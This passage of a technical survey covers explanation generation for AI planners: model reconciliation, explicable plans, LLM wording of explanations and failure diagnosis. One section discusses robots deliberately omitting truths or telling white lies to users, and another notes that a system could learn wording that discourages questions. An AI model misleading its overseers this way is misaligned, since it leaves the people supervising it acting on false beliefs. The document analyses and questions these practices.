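The simplest way to build such a tree is to take a conformant explanation and put a question before each correction that may be redundant. In the rescue, the robot would ask whether the commander thinks clearing rubble requires hands, and skip that correction if the answer is yes. A search over whole trees can do better, because one good question may make the rest of the explanation unnecessary. In the researchers' example, the robot asks whether the commander knows that a certain path has collapsed. The commander says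 yes, which leaves only models in which the plan is optimal, so the robot has nothing left to explain.

The standard search algorithm for such trees, AO*, would not choose that question. It adds up the costs of both answers, and if the commander says no, the robot still has to give the full explanation. The researchers therefore discount the more expensive answer. If the two answers lead to costs c₁ and c₂, the question costs

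min(c₁, c₂) + γ × max(c₁, c₂).

Suppose the answer "yes" leaves nothing to explain and "no" leaves three corrections. With γ = 1, which is the standard algorithm, the question counts as 3 corrections, the same as stating them without asking. With γ = 0.4, the value used in the tests, it counts as 1.2, so the search selects the question. With γ = 0, the search would not count the corrections after "no", so it could accept a very long branch there.

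The formula does not use the probability of each answer, although the annotated model contains these probabilities. If there is a 10 percent chance that the commander knows about the collapse, the robot will have to state an average of 2.7 corrections after asking, but the formula still gives a discounted cost of 1.2.

Both methods can be slow, so the researchers also offer an anytime version, which finds an explanation quickly and can then look for a shorter one. It searches depth-first and makes assumptions about uncertain beliefs as it goes. When it reaches a model in which the plan is optimal, it asks the user whether those assumptions are right. If they are, it gives the explanation. If not, it uses the answers to narrow the search and continues.

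### Tests on three planning domains

The tests used five problems each from BlocksWorld, Logistics and Rover. The researchers deleted five random facts from each planner's model to create the user's actual model, and then marked random parts of that model as uncertain. A program answered the questions truthfully on the user's behalf. For the anytime method, they recorded only the first explanation found. The averages per problem were:

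| Domain | Conformant | Conditional | Anytime |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld | 3.6 corrections, 60 seconds | 1.6 questions, 3.2 corrections, 97 seconds | 2.4 questions, 2.6 corrections, 17 seconds |
| Logistics | 4.8 corrections, 97 seconds | 2.6 questions, 4.6 corrections, 128 seconds | 3.4 questions, 2.4 corrections, 23 seconds |
| Rover | 2.8 corrections, 49 seconds | 0.8 questions, 2.0 corrections, 116 seconds | 2.2 questions, 3.2 corrections, 11 seconds |

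Asking the user questions shortened the explanations only slightly. Over all fifteen problems, the conditional explanations contained 49 corrections and the conformant ones 56, but the robot had to ask 25 questions to achieve this. In two Rover problems, the conditional method asked no questions and gave one correction where the conformant method gave two. This is odd, because an explanation given without asking questions has to work for every possible user, so the conformant search should have found it too.

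Sreedharan and colleagues conclude that the anytime method is faster but gives longer explanations. Its explanations were the longest in Rover, but they were the shortest in BlocksWorld and Logistics, probably because the method involved more questions. They were longer in all three domains only when compared with the conformant corrections that concern beliefs the robot is sure of.

A separate test compared the conformant search with computing an explanation for each possible model in turn.

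| Possible user models | Separate searches (seconds) | Conformant search (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.0 | 11.1 |
| 4 | 41.7 | 37.0 |
| 8 | 195.8 | 117.3 |
| 16 | 936.3 | 291.9 |

The conformant search is no faster with two models, but about three times as fast with sixteen. Its time still grows roughly threefold with each new doubt about the user's beliefs, presumably because each doubt adds another correction to consider. With ten doubts, a robot would therefore need a different method, or its commander would have to wait a very long time for an explanation.

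According to *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019), the basic drawback of using sets of possible models is that the robot must either ask many questions or provide a lot of information. The paper proposes learning to predict the effect of an explanation directly. In the version for classical planning in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, a program learns from people's labels to predict whether a plan step makes sense to someone who has heard certain facts. It then looks for the set of facts that is easiest to communicate and would make sense of every step.

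### Two teammates with different maps

A robot that explains a plan to several people faces nearly the same problem as one that is unsure what a single person believes. In Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati's earlier paper, *Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, the planner merges the models of everyone involved into one annotated model. Facts in all the models become known conditions, and facts in only some become possible conditions. The planner then runs the conformant search as before.

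In their example, the robot at P1 again has to collect data at P5, but first it needs tools from a teammate inside the building, who starts at P10. The commander watches from outside.

| | False beliefs | Expected plan |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | P1–P9 is open, P2–P3 is closed | The robot fetches the tools at P10 and goes to P5 through P4 |
| Teammate inside | The same, and P4–P5 is closed | The teammate brings the tools to P9, and the robot takes a longer route through P6, P7 and P8 |
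| Robot | none | They meet at P4, on the robot's way to P5 |

The search finds one explanation for both people: P4–P5 is open, P1–P9 is blocked and P2–P3 is open. The commander did not need the fact about P4–P5, which is included only for the teammate inside.

The timing results suggest that with only two people, a joint search is no faster than separate ones. Its benefit is that both people get the same explanation. Sreedharan and colleagues argue that inconsistent explanations could confuse a team that relies on a shared understanding of the task. But a robot that can speak to each person privately could leave the redundant fact out of the commander's explanation, and the researchers say the choice depends on the domain and team.

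Merging also adds combinations of beliefs that no user holds. If two people differ on ten facts, the merged model has 1,024 completions, and only two of them match a real person. The explanation has to work in all 1,024, so it may contain more than either person needs. In the rescue example, the permissive model even lists the path from P4 to P5 as both clear and collapsed.

### Omission through questioning

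When the robot asks questions so that it can say less, it takes advantage of gaps in the user's knowledge. Sreedharan and colleagues concede that this could count as "lying by omission". They add that people also choose which of many reasons to mention when they explain something.

All minimal explanations leave out some truths, but by asking a question, the robot can learn that an omission leaves a false belief uncorrected. Suppose a corridor that looks like a shortcut is open at the near end but blocked by rubble further along. The robot asks whether the commander thinks the entrance is open. If the commander says yes, the robot explains the rubble. If the commander says no, the robot's detour already looks optimal and the robot says nothing more. The commander has then accepted the plan because of a false belief, and the robot knows it. If a rescuer later needs a place to shelter, the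 commander will not think of that corridor.

A robot that asks "Are you aware that the path has collapsed?" tells the commander about the collapse whatever the answer, unlike one that asks a neutral question about what the commander believes. A robot could also correct every false belief that an answer reveals, even when the plan does not depend on it, which would take one more sentence in the corridor example.

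The ethics paper that Sreedharan and colleagues cite is about outright falsehoods. In *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018) asked 147 people online to imagine a building search after an earthquake. In one scenario, a truthful explanation of a roundabout route had to list several piles of rubble, whereas falsely saying that one door was blocked would have explained it at once. Among participants whose imagined teammate was a robot, about 60 percent approved of the lie. Across all the scenarios, most people were either clearly for or clearly against misleading a teammate.

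Another survey question is closer to omission. Participants judged a summary saying that the left and right parts of the building are not connected on the upper map, which was true but was not how the planner had reasoned. Only 15 percent of those with a human teammate objected. This suggests people may be fairly tolerant of selective but true explanations, though the survey did not cover a teammate who learns of a mistake and keeps quiet.

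Chakraborti and Kambhampati also compare the robot to a doctor who withholds information for the patient's good. They cite the British case *Chester v Afshar* (2004), in which a court held a surgeon responsible for not disclosing a 1 to 2 percent risk of paralysis. The patient did not have to prove that she would have refused the operation. By that standard, the robot's silence would be inexcusable even if the commander would have accepted the plan anyway. But the researchers caution that patients and doctors have well-defined expectations of each other, which human-robot teams generally lack.

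If a designer dropped the rule that every correction must agree with the planner's model, the same framework could produce white lies. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) gives the example of a personal assistant that lies to make someone eat healthily.

### Explaining within the user's vocabulary

A planner that knows almost nothing about the user's beliefs has to treat nearly every fact as new to the user, so its explanations become very long. *PLEASE* (Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2023) assumes only that the planner knows which task-related words the user understands. The user may know a word without knowing how it relates to the task. The planner can add anything it knows about the user's beliefs, but it may know nothing about them.

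The method shortens an explanation by "forgetting" unfamiliar terms. To forget a term, the program draws the conclusions that link the formulas containing it, keeps those conclusions, and deletes the formulas. Everything that followed before and does not mention the term still follows. The paper's example uses letters, but with the Fetch robot it could read:

1. The way ahead is clear.
2. The arm is tucked.
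3. If the arm is tucked, the center of mass is low.
4. If the way ahead is clear and the center of mass is low, the robot can drive.

If the user does not know the term "center of mass", the program combines the last two statements into "if the way ahead is clear and the arm is tucked, the robot can drive", which shortens the explanation from four statements to three.

Forgetting every unfamiliar term could reduce an explanation to "the robot can drive because the robot can drive". PLEASE avoids this with a limit on length. It takes an explanation from an existing logical solver, tries forgetting different sets of unfamiliar terms, and stops as soon as the result is short enough, so unfamiliar terms can remain. With a limit of four statements, the user in the example would still hear about the center of mass.

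Vasileiou and Yeoh tested the program on twelve problems from four planning domains. Most runs took a few seconds, but the hardest problems took about three minutes, and the underlying solver used nearly all of that time. Limiting the length to 80 percent of the shortest ordinary explanation cut a BlocksWorld explanation from 59 formulas to 46. That is still far too many for a person to read, so the limit would need to be much lower in practice.

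They also ran a study with 120 people, who supervised an imaginary robot on a grid and asked why it had sent data to their station. The researchers replaced some terms in the explanations with Greek letters and told each group of participants the meaning of one, two or three of them. Half of each group received an explanation that used only the letters they knew, and the other half received the standard one. Participants then rated seven statements on a five-point scale.

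| Known letters | "Helped me understand": personalized | "Helped me understand": standard | Statements with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.90 | 2.65 | 7 of 7 |
| 2 | 4.45 | 2.60 | 7 of 7 |
| 3 | 3.60 | 2.70 | 3 of 7 |

Vasileiou and Yeoh suggest that personalization may help less as the vocabulary grows. This would make sense if people who knew more letters found the standard explanation easier, but its rating on this statement hardly changed. Instead, the personalized explanation did worse in the three-letter group, which may be chance, since each condition had 20 people. The comparison also favored the personalized explanations because the standard ones were full of undefined symbols, which almost anyone would dislike.

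### Users who are only partly convinced

In the rescue scenario with sixteen models, the commander either believes that a path is open or does not, and the robot is unsure which. Methods that combine logic with probability can represent degrees of belief.

In *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024) give every formula in the estimated user model a weight, and situations that satisfy heavier formulas are more probable. An explanation must make the conclusion more probable, and it must also address any of the user's beliefs that make the explanation hard to accept. The following example adapts one of theirs to an invented scenario. The commander probably believes that the map is from this morning, and that a map from this morning would show any blocked corridor. The robot says that the corridor is blocked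 and that this makes the detour the best route. If the commander accepts both statements, it is certain that the detour is best, but the user model gives the two statements a joint probability of only about 0.1. This rises to 0.5 if the robot also explains that even this morning's map can miss a blockage.

To compare explanations, the researchers measure both increases in probability on a logarithmic scale and add them. Awkwardly, this means that if two explanations end up equally believable, the one that started out less believable scores higher.

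*Model Reconciliation via Cost-Optimal Explanations in Probabilistic Logic Programming* (Tang, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) allows both the planner and the user to hold probabilistic beliefs. Each model is a program in ProbLog, a language that combines logical rules with facts that have probabilities. In the paper's example, either rain or a sprinkler would make the ground wet. The system assigns a probability of 0.7 to rain and 0.7 to the sprinkler being on. The user assigns rain a probability of 0.3 and has not thought of the sprinkler.

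The method compares the most probable situation in which the ground is wet with the most probable one in which it is dry. For the user, these have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, so the user expects dry ground. For the system, they are 0.49 and 0.09, so it predicts wet ground. The system can resolve the disagreement with one change, by raising the user's probability of rain to 0.7, or with two, by adding the sprinkler and the rule that a sprinkler makes the ground wet.

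Tang and colleagues prove that, by this comparison, a statement is at least as likely as its opposite exactly when it has a derivation in which every condition has a probability of at least 0.5. This makes the search much faster, because the program can ignore changes of probability that do not cross 0.5. But the comparison is coarse, since a user who is 51 percent sure of a condition counts as agreeing with a system that is 99 percent sure. And if a user gave rain and the sprinkler a probability of 0.4 each, the overall probability of wet ground would be 0.64, yet the method would conclude that this user expects the ground to be dry.

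The researchers asked people to compare pairs of explanations from a warehouse robot, and used the answers of 100 participants to set a penalty for each kind of change. The penalties were similar: 0.87 for adding a fact, 0.98 for changing a probability, 1.02 for adding a rule and 1.15 for deleting one. Counting changes would therefore give nearly the same explanations.

In tests on randomly generated programs, search time depended on whether the system or the user believed the statement. When only the system believed it, the faster search took about a third of a second or less, even with 1,000 facts and 500 rules. When only the user believed it, most exact searches of that size exceeded the ten-minute limit. This case is harder because the system has to break every derivation the user has for the statement, whereas one good derivation is enough to convince them that a statement is true. An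 approximate version solved these large problems in 1 to 19 seconds on average, but its explanations had average costs of 57 to 80, so the user would have dozens of changes to take in.

The researchers did not test the method on plans. Explaining an optimal plan would probably resemble the harder case, because the planner has to rule out every alternative that the user believes would be better. The method also assumes that the user's probabilities are known. If they are not, a robot would first have to estimate how confident the commander is. Tang and colleagues plan to learn such user models from feedback.

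## Deciding whether, when and in what form to explain

The methods so far take the robot's plan as given and look for a good explanation of it. A robot can also avoid explaining by choosing a plan that the user already expects, called an explicable plan. Such a plan is usually less efficient for the robot and sometimes impossible. If the robot does explain, it has to choose when to speak and how to present the facts.

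### Trading plan cost against explanation length

*Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2018) presents MEGA, a search method that chooses a plan and its explanation together. In one example, a Mars rover that is already in position needs only one action to photograph an object. A Martian who has spied on the rover expects it to collect and transmit a soil sample and a rock sample first. The rover can take the picture at once and explain up to six differences between its model and the Martian's, or it can perform six actions and explain nothing.

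MEGA looks for a plan π and a set of corrections E with the lowest value of

|E| + α × (C(π, M_planner) − C*(M_planner)).

The first term is the number of corrections, and the second is the plan's extra cost over the robot's best plan. The weight α is the number of corrections the robot would give to avoid one unit of extra cost. The plan must work in the planner's model and be optimal in the user's corrected model. If α is high, the robot follows its best plan and explains it. If α is zero, it follows whichever plan needs the fewest corrections.

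MEGA does not allow any plan that still looks worse than an alternative after the explanation. In Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues (2019), in *Expectation-Aware Planning*, this rule can become a penalty instead. One way to write the resulting objective is

|E| + α × (C(π, M_planner) − C*(M_planner)) + β × (C(π, M_user + E) − C*(M_user + E)),

where the last term measures how surprising the plan remains.

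In a constructed example, a robot has three possible routes to a victim. The south corridor is 6 units long and looks clear on the commander's map, but rubble blocks it. The north route is 8 units long and passes through a hole in a wall that the map shows as intact. The east route is 12 units long, and both the robot and the commander know about it. The last three columns give the value of the objective for different weights, with the lowest in bold.

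| Route and explanation | Corrections | Extra cost | Remaining surprise | α = 0.5, β = 1 | α = 0.1, β = 1 | α = 0.5, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, explains the hole and the rubble | 2 | 0 | 0 | **2** | 2 | 2 |
| North, explains only the hole | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | **1.2** |
| East, explains only the rubble | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | **1.4** | 3 |
| East, explains nothing | 0 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6.4 | 2.6 |

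With the first pair of weights, the robot takes the north route and explains both facts. Lowering α to 0.1 makes distance less important, so the robot takes the east route and mentions only the rubble. If β is lowered instead, the robot goes north but gives only one correction, which leaves the commander wondering why it did not use the south corridor. MEGA would consider only the two options with no remaining surprise, and would switch between them at α = 0.25.

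The objective treats every correction only as a penalty, although explaining also gives the user a chance to correct the robot. If the robot goes east without mentioning the rubble, the commander has no reason to tell it that a crew has since cleared the south corridor.

Chakraborti and colleagues also demonstrated MEGA on a Fetch robot in a search task. Explaining the robot's best route required three corrections, about two newly opened passages and one blocked path. The route that needed the least explaining required only one correction, but the robot had to clear some rubble. Even the most explicable plan needed an explanation, because the route the commander expected no longer existed.

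They then showed 27 people a series of 12 maps and asked whether the robot's plan on each map was optimal. Participants earned 50 points for a correct answer and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. On average, the robot's optimal plans had a cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. Balanced plans, which accept a higher cost in exchange for a shorter explanation, had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction. Fully explicable plans needed no corrections, but their average cost was 16.

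Balanced plans came with shorter explanations than optimal ones, but participants asked for explanations about as often, because both kinds of plan looked wrong on their maps. They asked less often about fully explicable plans, but still did so about a third of the time. The 400-point penalty for approving an impossible plan encouraged this caution. Some participants asked far more readily than others, which suggests that one value of α will not suit everyone. These comparisons are based on only 25 cases with balanced plans and 40 with explicable ones.

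### Actions that inform the user

In expectation-aware planning, explanations are actions in the plan. Sreedharan and colleagues translate the two models into one ordinary planning problem, so that a standard planner can choose what the robot does and what it explains at the same time.

For each proposition, the translation adds a second proposition that records whether the user believes it. For each difference between the models, it adds a switch that an explanatory action can flip. The robot can take an action only if its preconditions hold in the planner's model and the user also believes that the action is possible. Suppose the user thinks that the robot can drive over debris. The move action then looks like this, with the names simplified:

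```
(:action move-p1-p2
  :precondition
    (and (at-p1) (clear-p1-p2)
         (user-believes-at-p1)
         (implies (told-moving-needs-clear-path)
                  (user-believes-clear-p1-p2)))
  :effect
    (and (not (at-p1)) (at-p2)
         (not (user-believes-at-p1))
         (user-believes-at-p2)))
```

The user's belief about the path does not matter until the robot explains that moving needs a clear path. After that, the user must also believe that this path is clear, or the move will look impossible. Deciding whether such a solution exists is PSPACE-complete, as is ordinary planning.

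The translation guarantees only that the user will believe the plan works. To make the plan look optimal as well, the program checks each solution it finds and discards it if the user's updated model still allows a better plan.

Physical actions can also change what the user believes. In the main example, the commander wrongly believes that a door is locked. The robot can correct this belief without saying anything by opening the door while the commander is watching. Most actions cost 10, going through the door costs 20 and clearing rubble costs 50. When each statement costs 1, the robot takes its shortest route and makes two statements, one about an open passage and one about a blocked corridor. When each statement costs 100, it goes through the door and only has to mention the blocked corridor. If any remaining surprise is penalized rather than forbidden, it goes through the door and says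 nothing.

A designer who wants the robot to keep its best plan can assign low costs to its statements. Sreedharan and colleagues prove that this works if the total cost of all possible statements is no more than the difference in cost between the robot's best plan and its next-best one. The proof covers only models without actions that have informative side effects, so those actions need separate treatment.

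The door example depends on the commander watching and drawing the right conclusion. If the video feed fails, the commander still thinks the door is locked. The commander might also see the door open and assume that someone else had just unlocked it. Designers have to specify such inferences or generate them with rules of thumb, and a wrong guess would make the planner's model of what the user knows inaccurate.

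In tests on five standard domains, the new method solved 39 of 75 problems, while an approximate version of the MEGA search solved 22. Most of the difference came from an elevator domain, where the new method solved all 15 problems and the older one solved one. The older search also considered only one optimal plan for each model, so it could miss better combinations of plan and explanation.

### When the expected plan confirms a mistake

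A robot that does what the user expects can strengthen a false belief. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (Hanni and Zhang, 2021) therefore models how the user's expectations change with each action. In its rescue example, a heat-sensitive robot must collect four objects from a burning building. The robot first takes a detour around a long corridor near the fire, so the observer may conclude that it avoids heat. The optimal plan would then send it through a short passage near the fire, which would look inconsistent. The active explicable plan avoids that passage too, although this makes the plan slightly suboptimal.

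The method starts by assigning a probability to each model the user might hold, and updates them after every action. For each step, it computes the probability that a plan the user now expects would begin with the robot's next action. It averages these step probabilities over the whole plan and subtracts a weighted plan cost. The robot can therefore take a surprising step early if that step makes the later ones easier to understand.

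Hanni and Zhang tested this with 60 people, who each followed one of three schedules for a taxi. The taxi had to collect four guests, and distant guests paid double. Participants initially believed traffic was light, but it was heavy, which made long trips expensive.

| Schedule | Guests | Taxi's payoff | What participants concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the initial expectation | Four distant | −2.4 | Traffic is light |
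| Most profitable | Two distant, two nearby, in alternation | 5.2 | Mixed opinions |
| Active explicable | One distant, then three nearby | 4.2 | Traffic is heavy |

The schedule that people expected lost money and left them with the wrong belief. The active explicable schedule gave up some profit but made the traffic clear. Participants reported a lower workload with it than with the most profitable schedule (p = 0.016). The difference in workload between it and the expected schedule was less certain (p = 0.064).

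This kind of communication works only if the user sees the actions and can infer the right cause from them. If the taxi chooses nearby guests, the user might infer that traffic is heavy, but could also infer that the taxi is low on fuel. One sentence about the traffic would remove the doubt and let the taxi keep its most profitable schedule.

### Before, during or just ahead of a surprise

If the robot explains its plan before carrying it out, the user can reject it without having to undo anything. This is especially important when an early step is irreversible. Suppose the north route begins with a drop the robot cannot climb back up. An explanation at the hole in the wall would come too late for the commander to choose another route.

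However, an explanation in advance has to cover everything at once, and it cannot include anything the robot has yet to discover or rely on the user seeing what happens. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that a robot need not explain an action's effects to someone watching them. For example, the robot can open the door instead of telling the commander beforehand that the door is unlocked. Explaining piece by piece can therefore take fewer words, as long as the user has time to follow the robot's progress.

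The robot can also wait to explain until just before the first action likely to surprise the user. It can find this action by comparing its plan with the one the user expects. It could also use Hanni and Zhang's step-by-step probabilities, where a low value would indicate that an explanation is due. On the north route, the right moment would be shortly before the robot turns away from the south corridor. By then, a busy commander might have forgotten an explanation given at the start, and if the robot waited until after the turn, the commander might already have ordered it to stop.

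Expectation-aware planning can enforce a similar rule by placing any explanation of an action before the action first occurs. But in the tests on standard domains, all the explanations came at the beginning of the plan. Those tests measured computation, so they provide no evidence about when users would best receive an explanation.

### Learning the order of the facts

When an explanation contains several facts, their order affects how often the listener has to rethink the plan. In the constructed rescue, the commander initially expects the robot to go south. If the robot mentions the rubble first, the commander will expect it to go east, then north after hearing about the hole. If it mentions the hole first, the south corridor still looks shorter, so the commander revises the expected route only once, after hearing about the rubble.

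Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues (2020), in *Order Matters*, learn a good order from examples. They use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people value from the choices they make:

1. People explain a situation to someone else, one fact at a time.
2. For each fact, a program computes the listener's best plan before and after hearing it, and measures how much the plan has changed.
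3. The program finds the weights for these changes, and for some features specific to the task, that make the recorded orders most probable.
4. For a new explanation, it searches for the order with the best total score.

The first experiment was about guiding a trapped person out of an office building after an earthquake. The program learned from 66 responses and matched 23 of 27 responses (85 percent) in new scenarios. Participants may have put a fire first simply because fires are alarming, so the researchers designed a second task with more uniform facts, all of them locations that had become dangerous in a damaged nuclear plant. In this task, the program gave large weights to changes in the actions of the listener's plan (0.44 and 0.46 for two measures) and a small weight to changes in the plan's cost (0.04).

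A new group of participants then played the person inside the plant. They heard about the dangerous locations in one of three orders and had to choose an escape route.

| Order of facts | Correct plans | Workload score |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 26 of 27 (96%) | 41.9 |
| Random | 41 of 48 (85%) | 52.5 |
| By distance from the start | 8 of 12 (67%) | 58.4 |

The difference in workload was statistically significant, but with groups of this size, the advantage in accuracy over a random order could easily be due to chance. The uneven groups are also a concern. The researchers recruited 163 people but used only 87 responses, excluding those who failed a check question or took longer than four minutes. If a confusing order caused more people to fail or run out of time, the remaining participants would make that order look better than it was.

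### Lists, text and pictures

A search for an explanation returns a list of model features, which most users would find hard to read. The constructed example below shows one such feature in different forms.

| Form | What the user receives |
|---|---|
| Feature list | `remove-has-initial-state-clear_path p1 p8` |
| Text template | The path from P1 to P8 is not clear. |
| Visualization | A map with the path from P1 to P8 marked in red |
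| Language model | Rubble has blocked the corridor from P1 to P8, so the robot has to go around. |

The language model's sentence is the most natural, but it mentions rubble and rules out clearing the path, which the feature does not.

*VizXP* (Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2021) presents explanations in two linked pictures. One shows the plan as a row of actions, with preconditions above each action and effects below. Colors mark these as wrong, missing or correct. The other shows the state of the world at a chosen step, for example with packages inside trucks and trucks inside cities.

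The researchers tested a version of this system on a delivery task with 200 people and analyzed the results of 169. They deliberately gave each participant a flawed description of the task, which either omitted the rule that airplanes can fly only between hubs or gave the wrong starting location for a package. Participants made a plan that was valid under this description and then received an explanation of the error. They answered seven questions about it and tried to correct their plan.

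| Measure | VizXP | Text | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 7 | 5.40 | 4.76 | 0.022 |
| Participants who corrected their plan | 69.8% | 62.7% | 0.41 |
| Average time for a successful correction | 203 seconds | 251 seconds | 0.48 |

The pictures improved people's understanding, but the study did not show that they helped people fix their plans. Kumar and colleagues suspect that some participants had not understood the original task well and had relied on a button that tested their plans, which was no longer available when they had to correct them. Another 11 people answered at least six questions correctly but still submitted a wrong plan, possibly because of slips.

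The improvement in understanding also needs qualification. The VizXP screen included the explanation as text, so the study compared pictures plus text with text alone. The VizXP group had used the pictures while making their first plan, which may have helped them understand the task before any explanation. The statistical test for the questions lists 193 participants, 24 more than the two groups contain.

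### Language models as translators

A language model can let users ask questions in their own words. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, use one to translate but leave planning and computing explanations to other programs. The language model first identifies the type of question and the goals it concerns. A planning program then computes which goals conflict, and the language model puts the result into words. These explanations cover cases such as a parent who doesn't have time both to cook dinner and to take the children to a sports match, but they do not correct the user's model.

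In a study, 131 people planned a family's afternoon to achieve the most valuable combination of goals. One group chose questions from a fixed list and received answers from templates. The other group could type questions freely or choose from suggestions, which the researchers had added because people in a pilot study struggled to think of questions.

The two groups did about equally well, averaging 20.8 out of 27 with the language model and 20.5 with templates. People who used the language model asked half as many questions (11.4 against 22.8) and rated the explanations as more helpful. However, one of their questions could trigger several computations, such as whether they could add any other goal. Their questions required 41.7 computations on average, so they did not use less information.

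Users of the language model who asked more questions tended to score higher (r = 0.33), while the template group showed no such relationship. The conversations may have helped, or more motivated people may have both asked more questions and planned better.

Fouilhé and colleagues reviewed 100 of the typed or suggested questions and found that the system had interpreted 91 correctly. Most errors led to an unnecessary request for clarification or an answer without the required computation. The system used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model even when it was new, so a stronger model might well make fewer mistakes. The researchers did not check whether the final wording was faithful to the computed explanation.

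### Adapting the wording to the user

An explanation that suits an engineer at the start of a shift may be too much at the end of it. *Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis et al., 2026) describes COMPASS, a system that adapts the wording of explanations to the user's estimated attention and understanding. It distinguishes AI experts, experts in fields such as finance, and non-experts. For each user, it chooses a detailed or concise explanation, a technical or casual tone, and a format (a list of steps, a paragraph or bullet points). It then puts these choices into a prompt for a language model, together with the planning problem and the plan.

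COMPASS cannot observe the user's attention directly, so it represents the choice as a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model for making decisions from imperfect signals of a hidden state. Vázquez and colleagues assume that another program can estimate attention and understanding, for example from eye movements or heart rate, and that its error rates are known.

COMPASS also counts how often users with the same profile have accepted or rejected explanations of each kind. It estimates the chance of acceptance as

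r = (accepted + 1) / (accepted + rejected + 2)

and gives the option a value of

5 + κ × 15 × r^0.88.

The factor κ is 1 if the option fits the user's state, 0.75 if it fits partly and 0.5 if it does not. The exponent makes an improvement to an unpopular option count slightly more than the same improvement to a popular one.

In a constructed example, users have accepted six of eight detailed explanations and three of eight concise ones, so r is 0.7 for detailed explanations and 0.4 for concise ones. Suppose detailed explanations suit an attentive user and concise ones a tired user.

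| Option | Value if attentive | Value if tired |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 16.0 | 10.5 |
| Concise | 8.3 | 11.7 |

COMPASS would choose the concise explanation only if the probability that the user is tired exceeds about 86 percent. At lower probabilities, the popularity of the detailed explanation outweighs the risk that it will suit the user poorly.

Vázquez and colleagues applied the system to a construction site and a farm, and ran a 32-person study, which they regard as a basis for more thorough research. The system learns from whether people accept an explanation, which is a weakness because a user may accept one that is pleasant to read but wrong. In a semi-autonomous team, a commander who is too tired to object might also accept almost any explanation. The system could then learn to favor wording that discourages questions.

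### Checking the wording against the formal explanation

A designer can check a text template once, when writing it, because it always expresses the same kind of fact in the same way. A language model writes a new sentence each time, so every sentence needs its own check.

Fouilhé and colleagues include such a check for questions. Before answering, their system translates its formal version of the question back into ordinary language and shows it to the user, who can spot any misunderstanding. COMPASS lets an expert review the formal planning problem a language model produced from a written description. Both checks cover the planner's input, but a language model could still introduce an error when wording the explanation.

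A similar check could work for explanations by model reconciliation. A separate program would translate the sentence back into a list of corrections and compare it with the original list. If a correction were missing, the program could apply the remaining ones to the user's model and test whether the plan was still optimal there. If the sentence added a claim, the program could look for it in the planner's model. Whenever a sentence failed the check, the robot could use a template instead.

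A sentence can make claims for which the planning model has no proposition. In the example about the path from P1 to P8, the model records that the path is not clear but not why. A program that translated the sentence back into the model's propositions might drop the word "rubble" and report a perfect match. To prevent this, the program would have to flag any part it could not translate, which would also reject some harmless phrasing.

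## Explaining a failed plan or the lack of any plan

An explanation that defends a plan is of little use once the plan has failed. If the planner's model is incomplete, an action may fail when the robot tries it, or the robot may observe something that contradicts its prediction. The planner may also find no plan at all. Researchers have developed different methods for diagnosing these cases, because only a failure during execution provides a plan to examine and a record of what the robot did and saw.

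### Planning with assumptions

Hanheide, Göbelbecker and colleagues, in *Robot task planning and explanation in open and uncertain worlds*, describe a robot called Dora that can search a building it has never seen. In their main example, Dora has no map and has to find a magazine. An ordinary planner needs a list of all the places and objects in the task, but Dora does not yet know of any meeting room or magazine. Its plan therefore begins by assuming that an unexplored spot leads to a meeting room (probability 0.30) and that meeting rooms contain magazines (0.80). The plan then has Dora drive there and search.

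The plan works only if both assumptions are true, which has a probability of 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24. Dora looks for the plan with the lowest value of

total cost of the actions + (1 − *P*) × *R*,

where *P* is the probability that the plan succeeds and *R* is the reward for reaching the goal. An unlikely assumption therefore makes a plan more expensive. When Dora discovers something that invalidates the plan, it makes a new one.

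Dora's knowledge has three layers:

| Layer | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | Facts about this building | This room is probably a meeting room |
| Default | General knowledge about rooms, objects and the normal effects of actions | Meeting rooms usually contain magazines |
| Diagnostic | Ways in which actions can fail, and possible new general rules | An object may be out of sight inside a container |

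In the default layer, moving simply takes the robot to its destination. In the diagnostic version, it does so only if the destination exists and nothing blocks the way. Dora uses the more complicated diagnostic versions of actions only after a failure, because they would slow down ordinary planning.

### From a failed search to an explanation

In the example, Dora reaches the meeting room and looks around from several positions, but does not see the magazine. It then searches the office where it started. When no unexplored places remain and every further plan is too unlikely to succeed, Dora declares a failure and looks for an explanation:

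1. It compares its predictions with its observations. Each search should have revealed the magazine's location, and neither did.
2. It gives the planner a new problem. The planner must keep the actions Dora actually took, but find different assumptions under which those actions lead to what Dora observed.
3. The diagnostic layer supplies new assumptions. Meeting rooms may have containers, and magazines may be inside them. If this meeting room has a container with the magazine in it, the failed search is no longer surprising.
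4. Dora finds a person and asks whether there is a container in the room and whether the magazine is in it. The answers update the instance layer. Two more questions, about where magazines and containers usually are, update the default layer.

The planner could also make the failure unsurprising by dropping the assumption that the magazine was in the meeting room. That would show only that Dora had not known where it was. Hanheide and colleagues rule out this "explanation by omission" by requiring the planner to assume either that the magazine is in a specific location or that it does not exist.

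The diagnosis can include only the kinds of failure that Dora's model covers. If a change could not have resulted from any of these, the method leaves it unexplained and tries to explain the rest. Designers write the diagnostic layer by hand, and the researchers concede that designers are unlikely to include assumptions they do not realize they are making.

### What happened in the robot trials

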